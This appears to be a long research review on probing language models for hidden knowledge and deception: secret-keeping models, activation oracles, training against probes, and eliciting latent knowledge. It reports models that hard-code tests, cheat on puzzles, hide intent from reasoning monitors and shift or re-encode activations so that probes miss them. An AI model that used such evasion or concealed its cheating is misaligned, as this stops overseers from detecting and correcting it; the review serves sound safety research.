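| Test | Representation shift | Re-encoding | Encrypted computation | Concept absent |
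|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Refitted linear probe, same place | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| More powerful reader, same place | Succeeds | Succeeds if the concept is still there in another form | Fails | Fails, unless the reader computes the concept itself |
| Search of all layers and positions | Succeeds | Succeeds if the readers are powerful enough | Fails | Fails, apart from chance results |
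| Intervention | Behaviour changes | Behaviour changes if the whole code is replaced | Behaviour may change if whole activations are copied | No related change |
| Fresh linear probes on identical text | Work on both models | Work only on the old model | Work only on the old model | Work only on the old model |
| Tasks that require the concept | Model still succeeds | Model still succeeds | Model still succeeds | Model does no better than guessing |

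Every reader gives the same result for encrypted computation as for an absent concept, so only the model's behaviour can distinguish them. If a model still chooses French word endings that match the user's gender, it still represents that gender, even if no reader finds it. Encryption is still the least likely explanation for the readers' failure, because the network has to be able to decode whatever it encrypts. It is more likely that the developer used the wrong reader or looked in the wrong place.

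### The label problem

Refitting a probe, training a more powerful reader and searching the network all require replies that the developer knows to be deceptive. Such replies are easy to get when researchers planted the secret themselves. But if a capable model's lies fool its auditors, the auditors won't have the known examples of deception they need to train a probe.

Missing labels can make even a perfect detector look poor. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, 200 of which are lies, and auditors catch only 100 of the lies and label the other 900 replies honest. A detector that flags exactly the 200 lies appears to raise 100 false alarms among those 900, a rate of 11%. If the auditors insist on a 1% false positive rate, they will raise the threshold until the detector flags only 9 of the 900. If the missed lies score about the same as the caught ones, only about 9 of the 100 known lies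 will stay above the threshold. Measured recall is then about 9%, although the detector ranked every lie above every honest reply.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the lies that auditors catch are clumsier than the ones they miss, a refitted probe may learn to detect clumsiness. It would still do very well in testing, because the only lies in the test set are the ones auditors caught.

Developers have several partial solutions, but each relies on some other source of truth. They can instruct a model to lie and train a probe on those lies, but when Hollinsworth and colleagues did this, their probe missed most of the lies the model told without being instructed to. They can also run unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and map the new activations back to the old ones, as Duan did, but this restores only what the old probe could detect.

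Researchers can also study models that already conceal information. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, argue that models trained to lie may not resemble natural cases, and study censored open-weight models instead. Researchers can check such a model's answers about a censored event against the public record. The dishonesty is more realistic in these models, but labeling it still depends on people knowing the correct answer.

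### Models trained to keep a secret

Planting a secret avoids the label problem because the researchers know what the model is hiding. The "smile" model was one of 20 that Cywiński and colleagues built from Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word. The training conversations were guessing games in which the assistant gave hints, the user never guessed correctly, and the secret word never appeared, so each model had to infer its word from the hints.

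The researchers compared black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, with white-box methods, which read its activations. In one black-box method, prefilling, they write the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", and have the model continue. In another, they have a separate language model guess the secret word from the hints.

The white-box methods need no labelled examples. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer, which shows which words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks an activation into a small number of learned features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Both methods used layer 32 and averaged over the whole reply.

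| Method | Access | Models whose word it found at least once in ten attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | Black-box | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | Black-box | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Prefilling before the game | Black-box | 15% | 2% |
| Prefilling after three turns of the game | Black-box | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another model guessing from hints | Black-box | 95% | 54.5% |
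| Logit lens, one candidate | White-box | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one candidate | White-box | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, five candidates | White-box | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, five candidates | White-box | 55% | 35% |

The white-box methods worked far better than asking, so the models did represent words that they would not output. But a second model that only read the hints found the word more reliably than the white-box methods did, so the secret was hidden only from direct questions.

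A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two secrets that are harder to guess. One model secretly treats its user as male or female. Another, built from Llama 3.3 70B, receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, numbers and a few symbols. It follows the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, but won't reveal it. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, guessed the secret from a reply and whatever a method had extracted.

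When the auditor demanded the secret directly, prefilling succeeded over 90% of the time for both the gender and the hidden instruction. White-box methods also helped, but less. The researchers explain that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so the secret was present in the activations during only some replies.

The researchers also ran a control on ordinary prompts, giving the auditor the same kind of information extracted from the original model, which had no secret. This didn't help, except with the Base64 instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The auditor's improvement therefore came from the secret-keeper's activations, not from the extra text in its prompt.

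No method worked well on the secret words in the follow-up. Prefilled models often named a wrong word, such as "secret" itself. But combining prefilling with a request for the word in another language sharply raised the success rate. The researchers suspect that training had suppressed the English word but not the underlying concept.

The way researchers plant a secret can also make it unrealistically easy to read. In a first draft of the follow-up, they trained the word and gender models without ordinary chat data. The secret then biased the models' activations in general, and white-box methods did far too well on the secret words. The final version used ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-related data. The 20 models in the earlier study were trained only on the guessing game, so the white-box rates in the table may be too high for the same reason.

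### Activation oracles

The logit lens works best on secrets that fit in a single word. An activation oracle is more flexible because it is a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. A developer could ask it "What is the secret word?" or "Is the model hiding something?" without collecting labelled examples of that particular secret.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt with one placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question. At each placeholder, they add the activation v to the oracle's own early-layer activation h, after rescaling v to the same length as h:

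h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 2), rescaling v to the length of h gives (0, 5), so the oracle receives (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle handle activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in size.

They then train the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about instructions the other model received, yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive, and tasks that involve predicting the words just before or after the activations. The oracle learns only from the original model's activations, so it has to generalise when it reads a secret-keeper.

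On the follow-up study's secret-word models, the oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It also did slightly better on the hidden instructions, at 59% against 52%, but prefilling did better than both. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle's wrong answers often sound confident.

### An oracle that doesn't report the word

An auditor may not have an earlier version of a suspect model that lacks the secret, and would then have to train the oracle on the suspect model itself. When Bersia and Gaintseva tested this, the oracle became worse at reporting that model's secret, although they had expected it to become a specialist in that model.

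The effect was clearest for models trained only on the guessing game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same word only 35%. Counting closely related words, such as "tree" for "leaf", raises the figures to 99%, 86% and 51%. Every oracle did worse on models that had also learned to refuse requests for the word, and the differences were smaller.

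The blind spot was specific to the word. Bersia and Gaintseva trained another model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability but "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the oracles' own activations. When the secret-keeper had been giving hints, probes near the oracle's last layer identified the secret-keeper's word about 93% of the time, almost the same as in the original oracle and well above the 20% expected from guessing. But when they applied the output layer to those activations, "leaf" typically ranked 3rd in the original oracle and 8,788th in the one trained on the "leaf" model. They conclude that the oracle represents the word but fails to report it.

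The probe result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The probes read activations averaged over the oracle's written answer, so if the oracle always wrote "tree" for one model and "banner" for another, the probes could separate the two models using those words. Bersia and Gaintseva also write that the models' activations enter the oracle at layer 18, but the probes were already about 98% accurate at layer 4. If both details are right, the probes at layer 4 could only have used the words the oracle had already written.

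An intervention gives better support. When the researchers removed the oracle's training changes from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the secret word rose. Removing them from earlier layers didn't raise it. This suggests that information about the word reached the middle of the oracle and that training had changed what happened to it there.

It is unclear how the oracle acquired the blind spot. In a post that shares the paper's title, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, the researchers suggest that an oracle built from a secret-keeping model inherits that model's tendency to hide the word. But the paper's appendix describes each oracle as a set of add-on weights for the original Qwen3-8B, with only the training activations coming from the secret-keeping model. If so, the oracle couldn't have inherited the tendency. It might instead have learned to ignore the word because the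 word left a trace in the activations throughout training but rarely affected the correct answers.

If the oracle inherits the secrecy, building it from a different model might avoid the problem. If it learns to ignore whatever is always present, auditors would need training questions whose answers depend on the hidden concept, which brings back the label problem. The experiments covered only one base model and five words, but they show that an auditor can't treat an oracle's failure to reveal a secret as evidence that there is none. The oracle's confidence is no guide either, because it was often confident in a wrong word.

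### Paraphrasing the text instead of reading the model

An oracle can also give a correct answer without reading anything hidden. About 600,000 of its million training examples require it to produce words near an activation, so it becomes good at reconstructing text. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and the oracle reports that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only be paraphrasing the text.

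Li and colleagues showed that activations contain enough information to reconstruct the input text and answer questions from it. They trained a separate model to do the reconstruction, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions. This method got 82% right on countries' currencies, compared with 79% for a model that read the activations directly, but only 58% on athletes' positions, compared with 66%.

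*Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test in which paraphrasing the text can't help the oracle. The researchers gave Qwen3 problems that were either complete or missing a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They took 54 short phrases from its reasoning that appeared in both cases and gave no clue to whether anything was missing, such as "No, because it's a". The oracle received the activations from each phrase in both cases and gave the same verdict for 53 of the 54. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

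The researchers don't report training a probe on those phrases, so the activations may have contained no information about the missing fact. They did compare the oracle with a probe in another test, using cases where a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer but the model's reasoning never mentioned the preference. The oracle distinguished these from ordinary answers with an AUROC of 0.60, while the probe reached 0.77. But they scored the probe on its own training data, which inflates its result, and they tested the oracle on only 20 prompts.

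The oracle's own knowledge can also make its answers misleading. When the researchers asked the oracle what Qwen3 was hiding about Tiananmen Square and other censored topics, it sometimes revealed more with no activations than with real ones. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen3, so it already knew the facts, and its training seems to have weakened the censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation of an oracle include a run without activations and a task the oracle can't solve by reconstructing the text.

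The oracles did detect one change that was barely visible in the text. The researchers pushed a model's activations slightly toward talking like a pirate, and a language model that read only the reply did not detect the change.

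## Which kind of concealment training produces

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a deception probe gives its replies a high score. The model can reduce the penalty by lying less. It can also keep lying in words that the probe scores as honest, move its activations past the probe's boundary, or store the concept of deception in a form that no linear probe can read. Which of these outcomes training produces depends largely on how the developer uses the probe's score to update the model's weights.

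### Gradients through the probe and scores used as rewards

A developer can add the probe's score to the loss and backpropagate it through the activations that the probe reads. Models trained this way in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* evaded frozen probes by shifting their activations.

Developers can also train a model against a probe with reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the high-reward replies more likely. The developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward without tracing how the activations produced that score.

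Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show the difference by splitting the gradient of the average score into two terms. If the model writes reply y with probability π(y) and the probe gives it a score s(y), then in simplified form

gradient of average score = average of [s(y) × ∇ log π(y)] + average of [∇ s(y)]

The log π(y) term changes how often the model writes each reply, and the ∇ s(y) term changes the score the same reply gets. Sending gradients through the probe keeps both terms, while using the score only as a reward drops the ∇ s(y) term.

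In a toy model with two adjustable numbers, a and b, a sets the probability p that the model lies, which starts at 50%. Changing b shifts the activations during a lie so that the lie's probe score is 3 − b, without changing the words. Honest replies score 0, so the average score is p(3 − b), initially 1.5 with b at 0. If p is the usual logistic function of a, the slope there is 0.75 for a and −0.5 for b. Training to reduce the score with gradients through the probe therefore lowers a and raises b, and once b reaches 3, lies also score 0 and are no longer penalized. Reward-only training lowers a but never changes b, because b doesn't affect the probability of any reply.

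In a real network, almost every weight affects both the words and the activations, so reward-only training still changes the activations as a by-product of changing the text. Because an activation also depends on the text before it, training can favour an opening or an excuse that happens to put the model in a low-scoring state. But it has no direct way to favour one set of activations over another for the same words.

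### The same probe used both ways

Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire compared the two methods on a number puzzle. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers into an expression that reached a target, but the prompt gave only an interval containing the target. A file held the exact target, but the instructions prohibited opening it. The model could also earn full reward honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the interval.

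With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that cheated by opening the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising the probe's score almost eliminated the cheating, whether or not gradients passed through the probe, and the share of honest solutions reached 96% to 98%. Removing the cheating attempts from the training data worked in only one of three runs.

After 150 updates, the original probe's balanced accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 in the models trained with gradients through it, but only to between 0.87 and 0.90 in the other trained models. A new linear probe reached 0.97 or 0.98 on all of them. The researchers tested every probe on the same attempts, which the original model had written, so the drop must come from changes in the activations, not the text. The test doesn't show how well the probes would do on the trained models' own attempts.

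They found the same pattern for harmful requests, using the Mistral and abliterated Llama models from the earlier study of frozen and updated probes. When they trained the models with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, even when they refitted the training probe after every update. When they used the same probe only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They also took a training method that didn't send gradients through the model's activations and added a term that did. With that term, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama. This is good evidence that the gradients themselves lowered the AUROC, although each setting had only one run.

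The loss also left a loophole for training with gradients, because it excluded any token whose activation was more than twice the typical length in the original model. In longer runs, activations grew past this limit and dropped out of the loss, which made the penalty look lower than it should have.

How far the harmfulness direction rotated poorly predicted whether the original probe still worked. The direction rotated by up to 62° on Mistral when training used gradients through the probe. But in a run without those gradients, it still rotated by about 50°, and the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84.

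### Hard-coded tests

In the puzzle, the model could easily earn full reward honestly. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) studies a coding task in which cheating earns more reward. The model has to write a Python function and can see the test that will grade it. If the function should reverse any word and the test checks whether "cat" becomes "tac", the model can write a general solution or just return "tac". Returning the expected answer is called hard-coding, a form of reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. The researchers subtracted a deception probe's score from the reward.

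Four outcomes are possible:

- The model stays honest and solves the problem.
- It hard-codes openly, and the probe still fires.
- It hard-codes but writes text that the probe scores as honest, usually by adding a justification. Taufeeque and colleagues call this an obfuscated policy.
- It writes deceptive text, but its activations no longer trigger the probe. They call this obfuscated activations.

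Running the same text through the original model helps to distinguish an obfuscated policy from obfuscated activations.

The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. Some models presented hard-coding as a sensible engineering decision, and others submitted the hard-coded answer and then admitted it was a hack. By the end of training, replies like these often scored lower than honest ones. Obfuscated activations also appeared, but they came from drift during reinforcement learning, with or without a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues prove that this is to be expected from policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that developers generally use for language models. The proof depends on the missing ∇ s(y) term.

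Models stayed honest when training combined a strong enough probe penalty with a KL term strong enough to keep their wording close to the original model's. Made-up numbers show why these can both be necessary. Suppose an honest solution gets an average reward of 0.8 and a hard-coded one gets 1. With a probe penalty of 0.1, open hard-coding still gets 0.9, more than the honest solution. A penalty of 0.5 lowers its reward to 0.5, but the model can avoid that penalty by adding a justification that the probe doesn't flag. If the justification's unusual wording adds a KL penalty of 0.1, this strategy gets 0.9, which is still more than the honest solution. Tripling the KL weight lowers that to 0.7, so the honest solution gets the highest reward.

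The honest models passed as many tests as models trained with no incentive to cheat, so the stronger penalties didn't reduce performance on this task. If the model could rarely solve a task honestly, the reward for honesty might be close to zero, and then no moderate penalty would make honesty the best option.

### Drift without a penalty

The most troubling result in *The Obfuscation Atlas* is that general deception probes can fail on models that never trained against a probe. Before training, these probes, which had learned from examples outside coding, detected hard-coding almost perfectly. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the coding task, their AUROC averaged 0.376 across four models, though results varied widely (standard deviation 0.261), according to Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that a probe refitted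 on examples from the coding task still separated hard-coded from honest code.

The share of the models' answers that called hard-coding acceptable also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%. The general probes may therefore have stopped firing because the models no longer represented hard-coding as deceptive. If so, the link between hard-coding and deception has weakened, which isn't simply a representation shift in the concept of deception. The activations still show which code is hard-coded.

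Jayabahu shows that a probe's score may fall below 0.5 because of its training data, even if the model hasn't learned to hide the truth. In his experiments, a model learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite answer. The true bit and the answer the task calls for always match with allies and always differ with rivals, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be measuring either. On a Gemma model that had learned the task perfectly, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu doesn't claim that the ambiguity in the labels explains the coding result. Still, a developer who sees a probe's ranking reverse should check what else its training labels could have meant.

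Drift can also lower a probe's performance in a way that refitting only partly repairs. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as a model trained on a coding reward. Probes refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The experiment doesn't show whether the remaining drop occurred because information disappeared or because it became harder to read.

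Drift matters even more when the probe supplies part of the reward. If hard-coded replies gradually score lower on the probe because the activations have moved, the penalty shrinks and cheating earns more reward. This can happen even if no part of the training targets the probe.

### Running the probe on a frozen copy

A developer can remove this problem by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training writes each reply, the copy processes the same text, and the probe scores the reply from the copy's activations. The score then depends only on the text, so changes in the trained model's activations cannot lower it. This method requires an extra pass through a second model for every reply.

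Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes this method for reducing hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B. Probes flagged claims that were probably false, the model proposed a correction or a retraction, and other probes graded the proposal. Hallucinations fell by 58% on held-out prompts, but most of this came from corrections made while the model was writing. Only about 10 percentage points came from the trained model being less prone to hallucinate. After about 360 training steps, the probes worked as well on the trained model as on the original, which suggests its activations had not drifted far in the directions the probes read.

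In Fel and colleagues' tests on harmful requests, training with a frozen copy reduced average harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01 on both models, compared with 0.16 and 0.19 for the method that sent gradients through the probe. The original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84 or 0.85. However, the models trained with the frozen copy refused 14% to 20% of the safe prompts in one test, compared with 2% to 10% for the other method.

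The researchers then trained for much longer, 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01 and the original probe still worked, but the models answered harmful requests with long moralising monologues or chains of refusal phrases. Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts, and Llama 58%. The frozen copy stopped the models from evading the probe through their activations, but training could still exploit the score by changing the text.

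### Penalising use instead of presence

A developer may want the model to keep representing a concept. For example, a model has to recognise harmful requests to refuse them. Fel and colleagues therefore also tried penalising how much a concept affects the output. They sent gradients through the model's activations, but the loss didn't require the concept's score to fall.

The effect on the concept depended on the penalty's exact formula. Let x be how strongly an activation represents the concept, and let g be how much the output changes when x changes. The penalty g² can reach zero only if the output stops depending on the concept, but (g × x)² can also reach zero if the network stops representing the concept, because x is then 0.

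The researchers tested both penalties on an image model that had to distinguish land birds from water birds. In the training photos, the type of bird always matched the background, so the model could succeed using the background alone. Both penalties made it rely on the bird instead. With g², the original probe could still identify the background almost perfectly. With (g × x)², the background information largely disappeared from the last layer, and even a new non-linear probe could not recover it. In that case, a probe's failure to detect the background correctly indicated that the layer no longer represented it.

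They also used (g × x)² to stop OLMo 3 7B, a language model, from becoming more sycophantic as it learned from pairs of better and worse replies. Sycophancy remained readable in this case. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe still separated sycophantic from firm replies perfectly.

### Whether longer training would find undetected deception

Critics argue that reward-only probes delay the problem without solving it. Reinforcement learning regularly finds strategies for which no direct gradient exists, which is why developers use it. If the probe occasionally misses a lie, that lie earns a high reward, and training makes similar lies more common. Critics also point out that the reassuring experiments were short compared with the training of the most capable models.

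This is a serious concern because training involves so many samples. In the number puzzle, each run had 150 updates with 512 attempts each, or 76,800 attempts. If one attempt in 10,000 were an undetected lie, about eight would occur during the run. A run 1,000 times longer would produce about 8,000, even if training never made such lies more common.

Defenders reply that rewards favour actions, not particular activations. For example, an exact rotation of the whole network could stop a frozen probe from working, but it wouldn't change the model's outputs, so the reward wouldn't push training toward it.

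This reply answers only part of the objection. It explains why reward-only training doesn't push a model to produce the same lie with different activations, but it doesn't rule out lies worded so that the probe doesn't flag them, which Taufeeque and colleagues found. Activations can also change as a side effect of training. When Gupta and Jenner rewarded a model for undetected harmful replies, in a setup with no honest way to earn the reward, about 30% of the evasion remained when the text was identical.

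Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that models that evaded monitors performed worse on a complex task. If hiding makes a model worse at its task, rewarding task performance discourages hiding. That protection would weaken if, with longer training, the model learned to hide with less loss of performance.

### When the monitor reads text

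Many developers monitor a model's reasoning trace instead of its activations. In 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* reported that penalising signs of bad intent in the reasoning didn't stop most misbehaviour and taught the models to hide their intent.

*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026), a workshop study, reproduced this on open models and examined their internals. The researchers rewarded models both for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. One task was a set of basic programming problems that the model could solve honestly, and the other, Largest Island, rewarded only cheating. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

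Linear probes on activations from the reasoning still caught a large share of the cheating. These activations had become less closely related to those from the answer, so a probe trained on one part of a reply might not work on the other.

The probes had an advantage over the text monitor because the reward didn't include the probes' scores. The result shows that a model can learn to fool one monitor while another keeps working, but the probes might have failed too if the researchers had also trained against them.

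### The dispute over training on internals

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a 2025 essay, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the information developers get from monitoring a model is too valuable to sacrifice for a better training score. He considers a model that produces an output X by some method M, and a technique T that developers use to inspect M. His rule is that developers should train only on X. If they train on T, they teach the model to defeat T and lose their ability to detect misbehaviour in the cases where they most need it.

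Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should at least study training on internals. A safe model has to behave well even when good behaviour is hard to specify through outputs alone. Internals might let developers specify things that outputs can't, such as whether a model acted for the right reason or only because it detected a test. Every training signal is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept behaviour as a signal but reject internals.

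He also thinks that people too often treat interpretability as a single tool that either works or breaks. Training against a linear probe might leave non-linear probes, activation oracles or probes for other concepts intact. Developers may also have less to lose than Mowshowitz's rule assumes, because Nanda doesn't yet trust any lie detector.

Nanda worries most about methods that regularly retrain the probe. Each new probe blocks another linear encoding, which might eventually push the concept into a form that is hard to probe. After training against a frozen probe, developers can probably train a new one that works. He also expects training on internals to work best when the model has an easy and desirable alternative, because gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution. The number puzzle fits this expectation.

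Nanda's critics reply that companies won't wait for the research. If a method improves a model and nobody has proved that it causes concealment, a company may assume that it doesn't. The critics want developers to show, before using such a method, that some reliable detector remains uncompromised. Nanda thinks frontier companies are unlikely to adopt these methods soon because their training systems are difficult to change, but others estimate that adding a probe to the reward would take only a few days.

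The experiments so far support Mowshowitz's warning about the particular probe used in the loss, but they don't support a general decline in readability. They also suggest a modest rule that both sides could accept, that several different detectors should be kept out of training and checked to see if they still work. A probe for the same concept at a nearby layer may be a poor choice, because in Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments the training probe read only layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward.

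### Which cases have appeared in language models

Representation shift is well established. It has appeared in language models trained with gradients through a probe, and in milder forms in models never trained against one. After Mistral had 400 updates with gradients through a probe, that probe had an AUROC of 0.30, meaning it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the layer.

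Re-encoding has appeared under stronger pressure in other kinds of network. Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction that carried an unwanted feature from a small artificial network and let the network keep training. When they recalculated the direction every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt a linear version between removals. When they recalculated it at least every 10 steps, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the feature, while an MLP probe explained 99%. The network was still 80% accurate just after another removal, although it could have reached only 65% without the feature. It had stored the feature roughly as a product with another feature, which is a graded version of the XOR code.

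This is the outcome Nanda worries about, but it came from one run of a toy network, and deleting a direction is a harsher intervention than penalising a probe's score. The network also needed a later layer to decode the product code. Without that layer, an MLP probe could still read the feature, but the network's accuracy fell to 50%.

The result was similar in the image model. The researchers applied LEACE, a method that removes all linear information about a concept, to the background at layer 9. A new linear probe at that layer then had an AUROC of only 0.59, but a non-linear probe stayed above 0.98, and linear probes could identify the background again within two layers.

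Researchers haven't found clear evidence of a non-linear code in language models trained against deception or harmfulness probes. In the long Mistral run, an MLP probe improved on a new linear probe by only 0.02 to 0.04, and by a similar amount on a model trained without any harmfulness penalty. The researchers refitted the training probe after every update in these runs, so frequent refitting didn't produce a non-linear code there. But the models were small, and 400 updates may be too few. Fel and colleagues say it is still an open question whether these results hold for frontier models and much longer training.

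None of these experiments found encrypted computation. Gradient descent is unlikely to produce it, because a partly correct key provides almost no training signal.

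## What each case means for eliciting latent knowledge

Developers may want a model to report facts that they can't check themselves, such as whether a plan that looks safe really is. How hard it is to get an honest report depends partly on how the model stores those facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its standard form.

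### The guarded diamond

The example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI operates it for them. The AI's core is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

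Some sequences only look good, such as one that might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor has to account for the swap or the picture to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond, but its only output is a video. More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough AI might find plans that fool those too.

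Christiano and colleagues would instead add a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A probe is a simple reporter that can answer only one question. Developers can train a reporter on scenes simple enough for people to know the answer and hope it still answers truthfully in scenes too complex for people to follow.

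### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by probabilities. The human network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

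A direct translator finds the predictor's variables that represent the diamond and converts its position into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe. If a robber walks out with the diamond in full view, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the robber leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator still gives that answer, but the human simulator answers that the diamond is there.

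People can only label scenes they understand, so the training data contain no convincing fakes, and both reporters get a perfect score. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 scenes in a predictable way, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those 10.

Richer training data don't fully solve this. A person could operate the vault, plan tampering that would fool a colleague, and label the resulting video herself. Suppose people might think of 100 software flaws, and she exploits number 9 while her colleague checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the colleague gets the wrong answer. A reporter that checks all 100 flaws gets this case right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

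AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor learns by gradient descent, which may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than it takes to explain that knowledge to a person. Christiano and colleagues compare this to protein folding, where training a model to predict a protein's shape may take much less computation than training one that can explain that shape.

The same problem affects practical methods. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a language model to adopt an honest persona that reveals what its usual persona conceals. If someone who saw only the model's output could have written the training data, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that outside reviewer. To avoid this, the model that generates the data is given both a biased and an unbiased system prompt, along with which one produced each response. The training data can then include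 information that a reviewer would lack, but this depends on researchers having created the bias.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model on evaluations of varying quality, conditions it on that quality, and then asks for the behaviour an ideal evaluator would reward. This is meant to get the model to use its latent knowledge to work out what such an evaluator would want. But if the model has learned to treat an ideal evaluator as a very attentive person, it could still behave like a human simulator.

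### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues judge each training strategy by a game in which a builder proposes the strategy and a breaker tries to defeat it. The breaker wins by describing a possible predictor for which the strategy could produce a reporter that gives an unambiguously wrong answer despite the predictor's latent knowledge of the right one. The breaker doesn't have to show that training is likely to produce this predictor. Real networks are messier than Bayesian networks, but the researchers see no reason why messiness would make an honest reporter easier to train.

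"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" requires a solution to work even in the worst case, because a method that works on current models might fail with little warning soon after models become more capable than people. It also requires a solution to use only slightly more computation than training the predictor alone, because otherwise developers who skipped it would have an advantage. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

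By this standard, re-encoding or encrypted computation can defeat a strategy just by being possible. There are no clear examples of either in language models trained against deception probes, which is reassuring for developers who use similar models and methods but does not help the builder.

### A representation shift

A representation shift doesn't change how hard it is to elicit latent knowledge. After the shift, a direct translator that reads a concept along one direction needs only new weights and a new constant, as any linear probe would. The new translator is no more complex than the old one, and developers can fit it using the same easy scenes.

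Refitting also brings back the original ambiguity. The activations may have one direction for whether the diamond is there and another for whether a person would think so. The two match on every training scene, so a new probe could learn either direction, or a mixture, and still have an AUROC of 1. Success on scenes that people can label therefore shows that the probe can read something correlated with the truth, but not that its output will match the predictor's representation of the diamond when that differs from what people would think.

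### How re-encoding can favour the human simulator

If both reporters fit the data perfectly, developers can try to favour the direct translator by penalising complexity. Christiano and colleagues thought this might work because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Re-encoding makes the concepts harder to locate, which weakens the translator's advantage.

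A comparison of description lengths, the number of bits needed to write each reporter down, shows how. Suppose a reporter answers questions about 1,000 concepts, and the predictor's activations have 4,096 entries. One direction takes 4,096 weights of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. If each concept lies along its own direction, the translator needs about 66 million bits. Suppose the human simulator needs 200 million. If the predictor stores each concept as the parity of several numbers, as in the XOR code, the translator needs one direction for each number:

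| How the predictor stores each concept | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 66 million bits | 200 million bits |
| Parity of two numbers (XOR) | 131 million bits | 200 million bits |
| Parity of three numbers | 197 million bits | 200 million bits |
| Parity of four numbers | 262 million bits | 200 million bits |

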